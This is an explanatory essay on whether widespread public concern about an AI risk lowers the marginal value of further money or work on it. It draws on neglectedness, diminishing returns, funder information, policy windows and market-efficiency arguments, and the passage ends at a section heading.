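# Does broad public concern about an AI risk lower the value of working on it?

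## What the question asks and what each answer needs to be true

Governments, foundations and individuals who want to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence have limited money and time, so they have to choose among risks such as AI systems escaping human control, people using AI to build weapons or seize power, fake sexual images, and job losses. A common rule is to work on problems that few others work on, because the easiest gains in a crowded area have usually been made already. By that rule, a risk that worries most of the public would seem to need extra help less than an obscure one.

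In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of US adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates, in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment (building AI systems that act as their makers intend) and control (safeguards that prevent disaster if they do not). For many other AI risks, its estimate is in the tens. An additional contribution would seem to be worth little if neglect is measured by public concern, but a great deal if it is measured by how many people work on the problem.

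### Marginal and average value

Marginal value is the good that the next unit of money or work does. Average value is the total good done so far divided by the number of units. Suppose four people pick apples from the same tree, one after another. The first takes the low branches and picks 40 apples, the second picks 25, the third 10, and the fourth, who has to reach for the top, 5. The average is 20 apples each, but a fifth picker would get far fewer than that.

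80,000 Hours' career guide uses fruit-picking to explain diminishing returns, where each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before. Returns can also increase, at least up to a point. For example, if the only ladder takes two people to carry, the second picker may add more apples than the first did.

Work on a problem can have high average value but low marginal value. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of childhood immunisation, which is extremely effective, but which governments and large foundations already pursue so vigorously that a new donor can probably do better elsewhere.

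"Lower" also needs a point of comparison. The claim is that additional work on a risk does less good than it would if the public were not worried about it. Even if that is true, the risk could still be the best thing for a given person to work on because so much is at stake.

### What "neglected" means

Crowdedness is the amount of money and work already going to a problem, and neglectedness is its opposite. People use "neglected" in three senses, and all three appear in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good with limited resources. The discussion began with Rockwell's *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?* (2023), where AIS stands for AI safety.

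Eli Rose, who worked for a large funder in the field, wanted "neglectedness" to refer to the resources invested in a problem, not the chance of success. 80,000 Hours defines it the same way, as the number of people or dollars currently going towards solving the problem.

By Jackson Wagner's higher standard, AI safety would stop being neglected when it looked like the campaign against climate change or the US defence effort, with hundreds of billions of dollars in government spending, a wide variety of approaches including fallback options, and a plausible path to dealing with the problem. Here "neglected" means that a problem gets less than it deserves. Ben Millwood pointed out in a reply under *JWS's Quick takes* (2024) that someone who believes alignment should get as much attention as climate change would still have to call it neglected even if an effective altruism conference dealt with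 nothing but AI.

A commenter called Linch compared AI safety with preventing the very worst pandemics, which received roughly $1 billion a year in quality-adjusted funding. Linch reasoned that if AI safety is ten times as important and tractable, the two causes become equally neglected relative to those merits once AI safety gets about $10 billion. Linch added that $10 billion might still be very little in absolute terms.

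From here on, "neglected" means only that few resources go to a problem. The "less than it deserves" sense makes the argument circular. What a problem deserves depends on how much good further work on it would do, so anyone who calls a risk neglected in this sense has already decided that further work is valuable and can't use the neglect as a reason to think so. It is equally circular to say that AI safety is no longer neglected in this sense and conclude that it needs no more help. The comparative sense has a different drawback, because a jump in pandemic spending would make AI safety more neglected even if nothing about AI safety had changed.

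If neglect simply means that few resources go to a problem, the claim that one more person working on a neglected problem would do a lot of good is empirical and can be false. Few research institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, partly because, according to 80,000 Hours, many scientists believe the problem is very hard. The organisation treats neglect as a good guide only when other people avoid a problem for bad reasons, such as placing too little value on future generations.

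### From public concern to a lower marginal value

Public concern is the share of people who say in surveys that a risk worries them. Salience is how high the risk ranks among everything people care about, and so how much it affects their votes, donations and attention. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is very worrying and then vote based on food prices. Resources are money and working time, and useful work is the part of those resources that goes to what needs doing.

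Treating concern as a resource can produce a very large error. The 80,000 Hours framework includes a table for scoring crowdedness by annual spending, full-time staff or "active supporters", using whichever gives the lowest score. A thousand staff corresponds to a score of 6 and 100 million active supporters to a score of 2, and each two-point drop means the problem is ten times as crowded. The worried adults in the Quinnipiac poll represent well over 100 million Americans. A reader who counted them as active supporters would judge the problem at least a hundred times as crowded as they would by counting staff, even though these adults may have done nothing about it.

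The inference from concern to a lower marginal value runs through four links:

1. Concern: many people worry about this particular risk.
2. Resources: their worry brings in money, staff or political effort that would not have come otherwise.
3. Work on the right parts: those resources reach the parts of the problem that matter.
4. Lower marginal value: the work leaves less for the next contributor to achieve.

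The inference fails if any of its steps fails. For example, people may be worried about a different danger from the one under discussion. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, so many people who fear for human survival may not be thinking of loss of control.

Public concern may fail to bring resources because salience is low. Even if resources do come, they may add less than they seem to because of crowding out, in which money or work from one source causes another source to give less. For example, if a government opens a research fund and a foundation then leaves the field, total funding may hardly change.

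The step from resources to useful work is harder to observe. A risk consists of subproblems that each need their own kind of work, such as testing, law, measurement or enforcement, and money for one does little for the others. For example, 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spent around $130 billion on preventing and limiting disease outbreaks in 2024, but most of it would not help against a novel engineered pandemic. Some went to vaccines for known diseases, and some to countering anthrax, which does not spread from person to person. The organisation guesses that under $100 million went to the measures that seem most effective in the worst cases. A field's staff, managers and projects also limit how much new money it can spend well (its capacity for absorption).

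Useful work on a risk may raise the value of the next contribution instead of lowering it. For example, a law that requires companies to test their models makes a person who can design a good test more valuable.

Even if one of these breaks occurs, the next contribution may be worth little for reasons unrelated to public opinion. For example, companies may already do the work for commercial reasons, or nobody may know how to make progress.

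### The case that concern lowers marginal value, and the case against

The argument that concern lowers the marginal value of work on a risk starts from how societies tend to respond to dangers they can see. Voters press politicians, who pass laws and fund agencies. Companies hire people to protect their reputations, and students and foundations move towards subjects that everyone is discussing. Forecasts of disaster often leave this response out. For example, programmers repaired many of the date faults that people expected to bring down computers in the year 2000. In the extreme case, a system is adequate, meaning it leaves no easy, known and important improvement undone, and a newcomer to a famous risk would find only difficult, obscure or minor things to do. The argument requires only that well-known risks are closer to that state than little-known ones, and that the response comes in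 time. 80,000 Hours reasons partly in this way. AI risk has become less neglected as prominent scientists and public figures have come to take it seriously, and the organisation suggests looking for odder issues "ahead of the crowd". These include the moral status of digital minds and gradual disempowerment, in which economic and military competition pushes humans aside even though each AI system does what its users want. But 80,000 Hours holds a moderate version of the view, since it still places loss of control among its top three world problems and thinks that far too few people work on it.

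Sceptics expect attention to produce statements and visible measures while the hard parts stay undone. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 contributed to the G7's work on AI the following year, which produced a set of principles and a code of conduct for developers. By 2024 the G7 was discussing the risks alongside AI's benefits. Carl Shulman, replying to Rockwell in 2023, proposed testing whether media attention leads more than a few hundred people to work specifically on the problem, and governments to prioritise it when it conflicts with their other goals. Shulman noted that Covid-19 had not ended the neglect of engineered pandemics. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, makes a similar case in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), arguing that companies and governments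 leave well-known precautions unapplied. Segerie's example is the screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences, which the US government's AI plan mentions but which is still not compulsory. Senior colleagues had often told Segerie that an institution was "already covered", which sometimes turned out to mean that one person had given one talk in 2023. Segerie's organisation does the kind of advocacy the essay recommends, as the essay acknowledges.

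For the sceptics to be right, there must be undone tasks that an extra person or dollar could get done. A list of undone tasks does not show this, since every problem has one. If a precaution goes unapplied because companies and governments do not want it, another technical paper on it will change little, and the next contribution is valuable only if it can change what they want. Segerie accepts this and concludes that extra effort now does more good in advocacy than in research.

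### Donors, people choosing careers, and advocates

The same level of public concern can therefore have different implications for different people.

Anyone else's money can replace a donor's. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes how the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, tries to equalise marginal returns in its global health and wellbeing grants. In principle, this means moving money between causes until the last dollar in each does the same amount of good. For a donor who works this way, public concern matters once it brings in another funder who would pay for the same project. The value of a donation also depends on whether the field can use more money. In a field with plenty of money and few experienced managers, another dollar may do almost nothing while another manager does a great deal.

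A well-funded risk may still be a good career choice, and personal fit can outweigh crowdedness. 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, and that fit matters less for people who contribute by giving money. On its scoring scale, moving from an actively bad fit to an exceptional one makes up for a hundredfold difference in crowdedness. Someone who starts training today will do most of their work years from now, so they should care how crowded the field will be by then. Rising concern is some evidence about that, though how good it is depends on whether concern brings more people and money into the field.

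Advocates try to raise public concern and turn it into policy. Persuading Americans that AI is dangerous is probably less valuable at the margin when 73% already say they are concerned. Turning that concern into votes or a specific law may be more valuable, since politicians have more reason to listen. A researcher who repeats a known result usually adds little, but repetition can help in advocacy. In Segerie's experience, policymakers are persuaded when several people independently make the same point to them, and funders are mistaken to treat this repetition as redundant.

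The advocate also has to know which worries lead people to act. In *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a technology founder new to the field cites a trial by the Social Change Lab in which British adults read about various harms from AI. Reading about human extinction did the least to make them willing to act.

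## Theory: how added effort changes the value of the next contribution

The idea that useful work leaves less for the next contributor to achieve is a claim about diminishing returns. People who compare world problems usually express it with a formula combining importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed an informal version around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a mathematical form in late 2014.

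### Three ratios

Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, writes the formula as three ratios:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal value. The same calculation works with hours of work instead of dollars.

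Suppose a problem receives $10m a year, solving all of it would do 1,000 units of good, and 10% more money would solve 1% of it. An extra $1m is a 10% increase, so it solves 1% of the problem and does 10 units of good. If the problem already received $100m, the same $1m would be a 1% increase, so with the same importance and tractability it would solve 0.1% of the problem and do 1 unit of good.

The formula is true whatever happens to returns, because its terms cancel. But keeping tractability the same while the budget grows, as in the example, assumes logarithmic returns, where each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. The total good done is then k × ln(r), where r is the resources already spent, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is a constant that depends on the problem's importance and tractability. Marginal value is the slope of that curve, k/r, so it falls to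 a tenth when resources grow tenfold.

80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* uses this rule and offers some evidence that returns diminish. By one estimate, expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars. The cheapest life-saving programmes today cost around $3,000 per life saved, and organisations such as the vaccine alliance Gavi have taken up most of the vaccination opportunities. These two figures are consistent with diminishing returns, but they aren't enough to show that the curve is logarithmic.

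The exact shape of the returns curve matters because crowdedness varies so much. Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if its resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance, and Kwa thinks most problems that can be solved in theory are at least that tractable. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be solved by one doubling, and such problems are rare. Kwa therefore expects tractability to vary by about a factor of 100 among the problems people consider, while the 80,000 Hours scale for crowdedness covers a factor of a million. A ranking of problems can therefore depend mostly on how much money each one gets, and if 1/r is the wrong rule, the ranking will be wrong too.

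### Why returns might be logarithmic

Suppose nobody knows how much money a problem needs, and it is as likely to need $1m to $2m as $2m to $4m or $4m to $8m. Each doubling of the budget then adds the same chance of success but costs twice as much as the one before, which is one argument for the logarithmic model. A commenter on Kwa's post calls this model essentially an "ignorance prior", a starting guess that people should drop when they know more about the problem.

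In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, Cotton-Barratt makes a different argument for areas that contain many separate problems, such as a research field or lobbying for a range of related policies. He assumes that difficulty varies fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude and that harder problems are not, on the whole, more valuable to solve. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $1m each to solve, ten that cost $10m and ten that cost $100m. People who start with the easiest will spend $10m on the first ten, $100m on the next ten and $1bn on the last ten. Each batch yields roughly the same benefit as the one before but costs ten times as much.

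Returns can be roughly logarithmic even when people don't choose their problems well. Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field where people know nothing about difficulty and work on everything at once, using an example with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. When total resources rose from 1,000 units to 2,000, marginal value fell by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithmic approximation can be inaccurate towards the beginning or end of a field. Many AI risks have had only a few people working on them for a few years, so they may be at a stage where the approximation is least reliable.

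Returns don't have to diminish. Kwa's example is a huge pile of rubbish in a back garden, where each load costs about as much to remove as the last. Until the pile is gone, the value of the next dollar doesn't depend on how much has already been spent. To cover such cases, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replaced neglectedness in 2022 with a factor they call leverage. According to *ITN framework*, leverage describes how existing work affects the cost-effectiveness of further work.

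The value of the next contribution also depends on how long the results of past spending last. 80,000 Hours points out that malaria nets last about two years, so the value of the next net depends on recent spending, whereas the value of the next grant for a malaria vaccine depends on all past spending on the research. By the same reasoning, if AI models need new safety tests every year, last year's tests may do little to lower the value of this year's, except through the methods they leave behind.

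### A risk with two subproblems

Public concern about a risk can lower the marginal value of funding every part of it and still make one part far more valuable to fund than the rest. Suppose a risk consists of two equally important subproblems, A and B, both with logarithmic returns and the same constant k. A receives $98m and B receives $2m. Public concern then adds $900m, 99% of which goes to A.

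| | Subproblem A | Subproblem B |
|---|---|---|
| Money before | $98m | $2m |
| New money | $891m | $9m |
| Money after | $989m | $11m |
| Marginal value before, per $1m | 0.0102k | 0.5k |
| Marginal value after, per $1m | 0.0010k | 0.0909k |
| Fall in marginal value | 10-fold | 5.5-fold |

Concern lowered the value of the next contribution to both subproblems. But before the new money arrived, a dollar did 49 times as much good at B as at A, and afterwards it does 90 times as much. A dollar given to B afterwards also does about nine times as much good as a dollar given to A before anyone was worried. So a donor who leaves the field because the risk now receives $1bn may be passing up a better opportunity than most of the original donors had.

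How much the value of the donor's contribution falls depends on whether they can tell A from B. If they give through a fund that splits its money between A and B in the same proportions as everyone else, the marginal value falls tenfold, in line with the tenfold rise in total funding.

B's advantage over A is A's money divided by B's. It would have stayed at 49 if B had received 2% of the new money, the same as its share of the old. A bigger share would have reduced the advantage, and B would have needed $498m of the $900m to eliminate it. But even 1% lowered the value of further work on B, because B had so little money to start with.

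### Behmer's model: what low funding says about quality

In the example, B is as good as A by assumption. Real donors don't know this, and the fact that 99% of the money went elsewhere could be a sign that B is a dead end. Behmer, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, published a simple model of this problem in 2018. It starts from an equation for the good that a cause does:

Impact = (known quality + unknown quality) × ln(r)

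Quality here means importance and tractability together. Known quality is the donor's own estimate. Unknown quality is whatever the donor has missed, good or bad, and it averages zero. The r stands for the money from other funders, which the model treats as fixed whatever the donor does. The marginal value of a small gift is the slope of the curve:

Marginal value = (known quality + unknown quality) ÷ r

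Suppose first that the other funders' choices are unrelated to unknown quality, perhaps because they give at random or have values unrelated to the donor's. Low funding is then not evidence about a cause's unknown quality. The donor's best guess of a gift's value is known quality divided by r, so if two causes look equally good and one has half the money, a gift to that one should do twice as much good.

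Suppose the other funders know things the donor doesn't and want roughly the same outcomes. They will have given more to causes that are better in ways the donor can't see, so a small r is evidence of lower quality. This offsets some of the gain from dividing by a smaller number. Low funding still predicts high marginal value, but less strongly than diminishing returns alone would suggest.

In the extreme case, the other funders share the donor's values completely, have at least as much information and move their money to wherever it does most good. Suppose the good done by the next $1m is a cause's rating divided by the millions it has already received. The donor rates two causes at 20 each, but the other funders know that the first should be rated 10 and the second 30, and have given them $10m and $30m. The donor expects the next $1m to do 2 units of good at the first cause (20 ÷ 10) and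 0.67 at the second (20 ÷ 30). In fact it does 1 unit at either (10 ÷ 10 or 30 ÷ 30), so lower funding no longer means higher marginal value.

Behmer adds that such funders would give nothing to a cause only if its marginal value was below that of the causes they support, so the most neglected causes would be the worst ones to fund. The point is sound, but the equation can't represent it, since 1/r is infinite when r is zero.

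Behmer concludes that asking why a problem is underfunded is better than asking how underfunded it is. In the model, the donor estimates how much of the funding gap comes from a difference in values, such as other people caring less about future generations. That part of the gap is unrelated to quality, so it predicts marginal value as well as low funding would if the other funders had chosen at random. 80,000 Hours cites a related rule of thumb that someone who cares about a thing X times more than the average person should expect to do X times as much good, by their own standards, by working on it. Its career guide lists other bad reasons for neglect. People give more when they can see individual victims, favour causes that are already popular, and rarely prepare for kinds of disaster that have never happened.

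In this model, neglect is a more useful guide to where to work when funders are less well informed. If new money for a risk that frightens the public follows headlines, the split between A and B is weak evidence of which is better, and B's low funding is a good reason to look at it. If experts who have studied both subproblems direct the money, B's lack of funding is evidence against working on it.

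### Do returns to research and politics diminish?

Behmer also doubted that diminishing returns are the normal case for charitable work. A commenter disagreed, citing evidence from research and politics. For research, the commenter cited *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a paper that 80,000 Hours also uses. In it, four economists found that progress in crop yields, medicine and computer chips takes more and more effort.

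Behmer replied that the economists had measured the effort needed to double output. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but chips now hold about a million times as many transistors. Each researcher therefore adds about 58,000 times as many transistors a year as before. Behmer thinks altruists should care about the absolute amount of good done, just as a health programme's value depends on how many lives it saves rather than the percentage change.

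This is a fair objection to using the paper as proof that marginal value falls, but transistors are a poor comparison for work on a risk. Such work can at most reduce the chance of disaster to zero. If early work cuts that chance from 20% to 10%, later work can't cut it by more than another 10 percentage points, so returns have to diminish at some point.

For politics, the commenter cited studies of lobbying and campaign finance. Behmer read the lobbying study as finding that lobbying is more effective on issues that get little public attention, and objected that this compares different issues and doesn't show that the second dollar spent on an issue achieves less than the first. The finding still matters for the question of public concern, because it suggests that attention itself can make lobbying less effective. Behmer made a similar objection to the campaign finance study, which reported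 an effect of advertising in primaries and local elections but not in general elections.

Behmer also had a theoretical reason for doubt. In a competitive market, firms with increasing returns expand until those returns run out. Donors put much less pressure on charities to expand in this way, so a charity or a whole field could remain too small for years.

### When more effort raises the value of the next contribution

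Feng, writing on the same forum in 2026, lists several causes of increasing returns. A safety standard becomes more useful as more companies adopt it. Some projects have large fixed costs, so the first money achieves nothing visible. People get better at their work with practice. Feng thinks that most real returns follow an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. On the first part of this curve, money attracted by public concern raises the value of the next dollar.

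Feng's main example is solar power, which Feng thinks is only at the start of the steep part of the curve despite enormous investment. Solar costs have fallen as people have built more panels. But a donor can't infer from this how much the next dollar would do when governments and companies are already spending hundreds of billions, and Feng doesn't estimate it.

80,000 Hours accepts that returns to added effort can increase within an organisation, or while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, but expects them to diminish in broad areas. It estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which is past that point. Many other AI risks have only tens of people working on them, so returns there may still be increasing. If so, growing public concern could, by attracting more researchers, lower the value of the next researcher in alignment but raise it for a risk that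 has hardly any.

#### Thresholds

A legislative majority is a threshold. If a bill needs 51 votes out of 100, one more vote is worth the whole bill when it has 50 and nothing when it has 20 or 70. An advocate usually doesn't know the exact count. Suppose support is equally likely to be any number from 46 to 55, so that one more vote has a one in ten chance of deciding the outcome. Before the public was worried, support might have been between 6 and 15, and the same vote would have had no chance of deciding anything. Once concern has pushed support above 55, another vote is again worth nothing.

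Some technical problems also yield their value only once they are solved. Arepo's *Against neglectedness* (2017) calls these "clustered value problems" and gives vaccines and the elimination of an infectious disease as examples. A commenter on an 80,000 Hours update mentioned a drug known to cost $1bn to develop. When funding stands at $10m, doubling it pays for another 1% of the drug, and at $100m, another 10%. Between those two points, tractability rises tenfold and neglectedness falls tenfold, so their product is unchanged and each dollar, early or late, pays for a billionth of the drug.

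But the early money is wasted if the rest never arrives. A commenter on Kwa's post noted that when Covid-19 appeared, increasing funding from $1m to $2m would have given no appreciable chance of making and distributing a vaccine, while increasing it from $100bn to $200bn would have given a real one. In that case, far more than $2m was obviously coming. For a less famous problem, public concern may persuade an early donor that others will pay for the rest.

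A problem can also have one part of predictable difficulty and another of unknown difficulty. The Global Priorities Project considers a task whose predictable part takes 1,000 units of work. Less work than that cannot finish the task, but logarithmic returns might still be a reasonable guess for work beyond the first 1,000 units.

#### Money and people

Two inputs are complementary when having more of one makes the other do more good. A commenter on *Against neglectedness* suggested calculating a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding times the square root of its talent. A field with 100 units of each then has 100 units of effective resources, and an extra unit of either input adds about half a unit. If concern quadruples the funding but brings in no talent, effective resources double to 200. An extra unit of talent then adds about one unit of effective resources, and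 an extra unit of funding adds about a quarter of a unit.

The money that concern brings doubles the effective resources an extra researcher adds, but not necessarily the good that researcher does. If returns to effective resources are logarithmic, each unit does half as much good once the field has doubled in size. The two effects cancel, and the extra researcher is worth the same as before. An extra researcher becomes more valuable only if returns diminish more slowly than that, or if money and talent depend on each other more than they do in the formula, as when a laboratory has unused equipment and nobody qualified to run it. Even when the effects cancel, the new money lowers the value of the next dollar but not that of the next researcher.

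Feng points out that such mismatches tend to last, because funders can move money quickly while people need years to train.

#### Policy windows

Concern can also change the value of work finished long before. The political scientist John Kingdon described how this happens in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how the US government takes up issues. Kingdon divided policymaking into three largely separate streams: officials notice problems, specialists draft and revise proposals, and the political situation changes with elections and the public mood. During what Kingdon called policy windows, often after a crisis or a change of government, advocates can attach a proposal to a problem that politicians suddenly want to deal with. These windows tend to close quickly, so a proposal that is already drafted has a large advantage.

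A burst of public concern can raise the value of some contributions and lower the value of others. Suppose someone drafts a law requiring safety tests for AI models, and no politician is interested. Three years later a serious accident alarms the public, and for a few months the draft is very valuable, as is the time of anyone who can explain it to a committee. Someone who starts a rival draft in the week of the accident may finish too late.

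The best time to write the draft may therefore be before the public is worried, when few people see any use for it. Its expected value then is its value if a policy window opens in time, multiplied by the chance that one does. Kingdon's account explains why these windows matter but gives no figure for that chance.

#### Causes that are too neglected

*A cause can be too neglected* (Šimčikas, 2020) describes the opposite case, in which a lack of earlier work can make a problem harder to work on. Šimčikas had looked into the welfare of baitfish, of fish bred to stock lakes and rivers, and of rodents fed to pet snakes. Almost nobody seemed to be working on these issues, which at first looked like an advantage. A newcomer would face three problems that someone funding a suicide hotline would not: they would have no earlier research to build on, would probably have to found an organisation staffed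 by beginners, and would need to persuade donors to care about something they had never heard of.

If this is right, public concern can raise marginal value by reducing the set-up work. For example, a new group working on a widely known risk doesn't have to begin every conversation with a donor by explaining that the risk exists.

Commenters added that the size of the contribution matters. A small grant to an untouched cause may go entirely on set-up costs, while a large one covers those costs and also funds productive work. One commenter proposed measuring neglectedness for an investment of a given size instead of for one extra dollar. Another, writing under Kwa's post, had looked into adapting to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisations working on it, so donors had nothing to fund.

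Šimčikas calls this a minor argument, because the first work on a new cause also shows whether the cause is worth pursuing. 80,000 Hours makes the same point. When it counts the value of that information, it isn't sure that returns increase even at very small scales.

### Neglected solutions to crowded problems

A problem can be well funded while good solutions to it receive very little money. In *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, Linsefors (2023) proposes counting the resources that go to a particular solution instead of to the problem as a whole. Mass immunisation is well funded, but if charities spent just as much on disease and chose worse methods, it would be a neglected solution to a well-funded problem. Linsefors's real example is nuclear war. Prevention receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but only a small fraction of total funding goes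 to reducing the harm of a nuclear winter, for example through research on foods that can be produced without sunlight.

Another of Linsefors's examples wrongly describes rainforest protection as a neglected answer to climate change. A commenter replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions. The mistake is easy to make, because someone who knows only a few of the organisations in a field will underestimate how much the field spends.

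When a problem has plenty of money and talent, there is also more reason to suspect that people have left a solution alone because it doesn't work. This is Behmer's point applied to solutions within a problem. A neglected solution still has to do better than the ones many people are working on. A commenter who worked in biotechnology gave the example of a start-up that made sensors from aptamers, molecules that bind to specific targets. It had little or no competition from other aptamer sensor companies but a great deal in the market for laboratory tests, because customers had many other ways to test for the same things.

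Another commenter described a further difficulty for people choosing careers. A broad problem will probably still exist in 10 or 20 years, but the best solution to it may have changed several times by then. The argument for neglected solutions is more useful to donors, because they can switch to a different solution next year.

#### Is badly spent money a form of neglect?

One defence of work on a crowded problem is that the problem is still neglected because most of the money is wasted. In the discussion of Linsefors's post, one participant defended calling help for the global poor neglected. Another objected that official development aid comes to nearly $200bn a year, and that the term "neglected" needs serious refinement if it covers a problem with that much money. The critic added that calling an area neglected because people spend money badly there is a subjective judgement that is hard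 to turn into a useful principle. The defender replied that much of the aid serves other political goals, and that the total is small next to a world economy of over $100 trillion.

The critic is right that a problem with $200bn in spending is not neglected, even if people spend the money badly. But bad spending may leave particular subproblems with almost no funding. The problem as a whole can then be crowded while part of it is neglected, and people can check both claims by counting what is spent on each.

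The amount of existing effort depends on what counts as work on the problem. The same critic suggested that all of Alphabet's operating expenses, $203bn in 2022, could count as spending on AI safety, since the company does not want to end the world. The reply was that only a tiny fraction of its staff worked on alignment. 80,000 Hours recommends counting only the effort of people who set out to solve the problem, then lowering the tractability score if others are making progress on it by accident. For example, most progress against ageing has probably come from general biomedical research. A donor who counts only the few institutes that study the causes of ageing will overestimate how many easy discoveries are left.

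#### Matching importance with spending

Combining the importance of a whole problem with the spending on one part of it causes an even larger error. 80,000 Hours warns that importance and neglectedness have to refer to the same problem. This mistake is especially easy to make with a well-known risk, because someone can measure importance by the whole widely feared catastrophe but count only the spending of the three or four groups that use a certain method.

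In the earlier example, A and B were equally important. Suppose instead that B accounts for 1% of the risk and A for 99%. An analyst who credits B with the importance of the whole risk overstates its marginal value a hundredfold, and after the $900m arrives will rate a dollar given to B as about 90 times as valuable as one given to A. In fact, a dollar given to B does half as much good as one given to A before the concern, and about nine-tenths as much afterwards.

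## Theory: the comparison with efficient markets

In Behmer's model, low funding is a better guide to marginal value when other funders have overlooked something or don't care about it. The stock market is the standard example of a system in which people overlook very little, and economists can explain clearly why. Comparing a feared risk with a share price helps show when a newcomer should expect that the best opportunities are already taken.

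### Why a share price is hard to beat

Suppose a company's shares sell for $8 and public information suggests that they are worth $10. An investor who notices this buys some, which pushes up the price. At $9 the shares are still a bargain, so others keep buying until the price is about $10. The early buyers have made money, but someone who makes the same discovery a week later gains nothing because the shares are no longer underpriced.

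If the shares start at $12, investors can profit by borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back after the price has fallen. This short-selling pushes the price down towards $10.

Economists call a price efficient when nobody can use the available information to predict its average movement. The price may still turn out to be wrong, since later news can double or halve it. But an amateur who thinks a share is obviously too cheap has probably missed something that the professionals know.

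Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI escaping human control, tells an old joke about efficient markets. An economist sees a $20 note on the pavement and says it can't be real, because someone would have picked it up. Yudkowsky comments that a note on a quiet street may well be real, but one that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably fake or glued down.

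Many people notice a risk that worries most of the public, just as many people pass through the station. But the inference that money there would already have been picked up also assumes that the passers-by want it and can pick it up.

### What takes the place of profit

An investor who corrects a share price keeps the profit, but someone who reduces a risk to everyone usually gets only a tiny part of the benefit.

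Suppose a safeguard would cost an AI start-up $10m and cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. On average it saves the world $10bn, a thousand times its cost. But a start-up worth $500m can't lose more than $500m, so the safeguard saves its owners at most $5m. Unless they care about the harm to themselves and other people, they have no reason to pay for it.

GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013), in which Karnofsky compared charity with financial markets, lists other rewards: recognition, pride in doing a job well and altruism. Foundation staff often told GiveWell that they were drawn to areas others had neglected. If enough people have such motives, some of the best opportunities will get funded even though nobody ranks all the world's problems.

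Public concern can increase these rewards. A politician gets more credit for a law on AI when voters fear AI, and a scientist who works on a famous danger can more easily explain the work to a university. But voters and journalists reward what they can see, so a useless but visible measure may bring as much credit as a useful one. In that case, competition for credit won't reliably produce the useful one.

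Risks also have no equivalent of a share price. An investor can compare a company's share price with an estimate of its value, but a donor has no published figure for how much cheap risk reduction remains.

### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

Yudkowsky distinguishes efficiency from two other properties that are easily confused with it. Short-term share prices are efficient because investors can profit from errors in either direction, and their trades correct those errors.

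A market is inexploitable if an outsider can't make an unusual profit in it, even if some of its prices are wrong. Yudkowsky's example is an imaginary town with 10,000 houses for sale. Twenty thousand people believe that prices can only go up, and they bid against one another. Ten thousand fund managers know that the local oil business may collapse, but they can't short-sell houses, so prices stay too high. There are hardly any bargains either, because one of the managers would buy any house that came up for much less than it was worth.

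Adequacy concerns what a system achieves with the resources it uses. Yudkowsky defines it relative to a rate. For example, a health system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if it has already taken every obvious chance to save that many lives at that price. Stating the rate answers a critic who complained that any civilisation looks inadequate compared with an imaginary, cleverer one.

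Yudkowsky's example of inadequacy is the treatment of winter depression. The standard treatment, half an hour a day in front of a bright lamp, had not cured Yudkowsky's wife. Yudkowsky searched for studies of much brighter light throughout the home, found none, and hung up about 130 LED bulbs. Most of her symptoms went away. One patient without a control group is very weak evidence that the treatment works, but the lack of studies was also weak evidence against it if researchers had little to gain from running them. A commenter suggested that the makers of the standard lamps, who could charge medical-device prices, had no interest in paying for research on cheap bulbs.

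Yudkowsky did not expect to get rich or famous from the bulbs. Even when a system leaves important work undone, an outsider may have no easy way to win money or attention, because people inside it already compete fiercely for both. Similarly, a newcomer to a famous AI risk might find grants and press coverage hard to get even though useful tasks remain.

#### When one more person is enough

Yudkowsky uses a simplified model of academic research to show what a single person can change. Every project needs a researcher and a grantmaker. The grantmakers want to do as much good as possible, but the researchers want citations, so nobody works on a project that would save many lives and attract few citations.

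In the example, the first researcher willing to give up citations can then take the best of these projects, which yields 1,000 years of healthy life per dollar. The second takes the next best, which yields 500. The marginal value of altruistic researchers therefore starts very high and falls quickly.

Now suppose that researchers and grantmakers both want prestige, which the neglected projects don't offer. One altruistic researcher achieves nothing alone because no one will fund the work, and neither does one altruistic grantmaker, because no one will do it. So when sceptics point to a precaution that no one has taken, the value of one more person depends on how many problems are blocking it.

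### Three reasons why important work stays undone

Yudkowsky gives three general causes of inadequacy, and each could apply to an AI risk that most people fear.

#### The people who decide don't benefit

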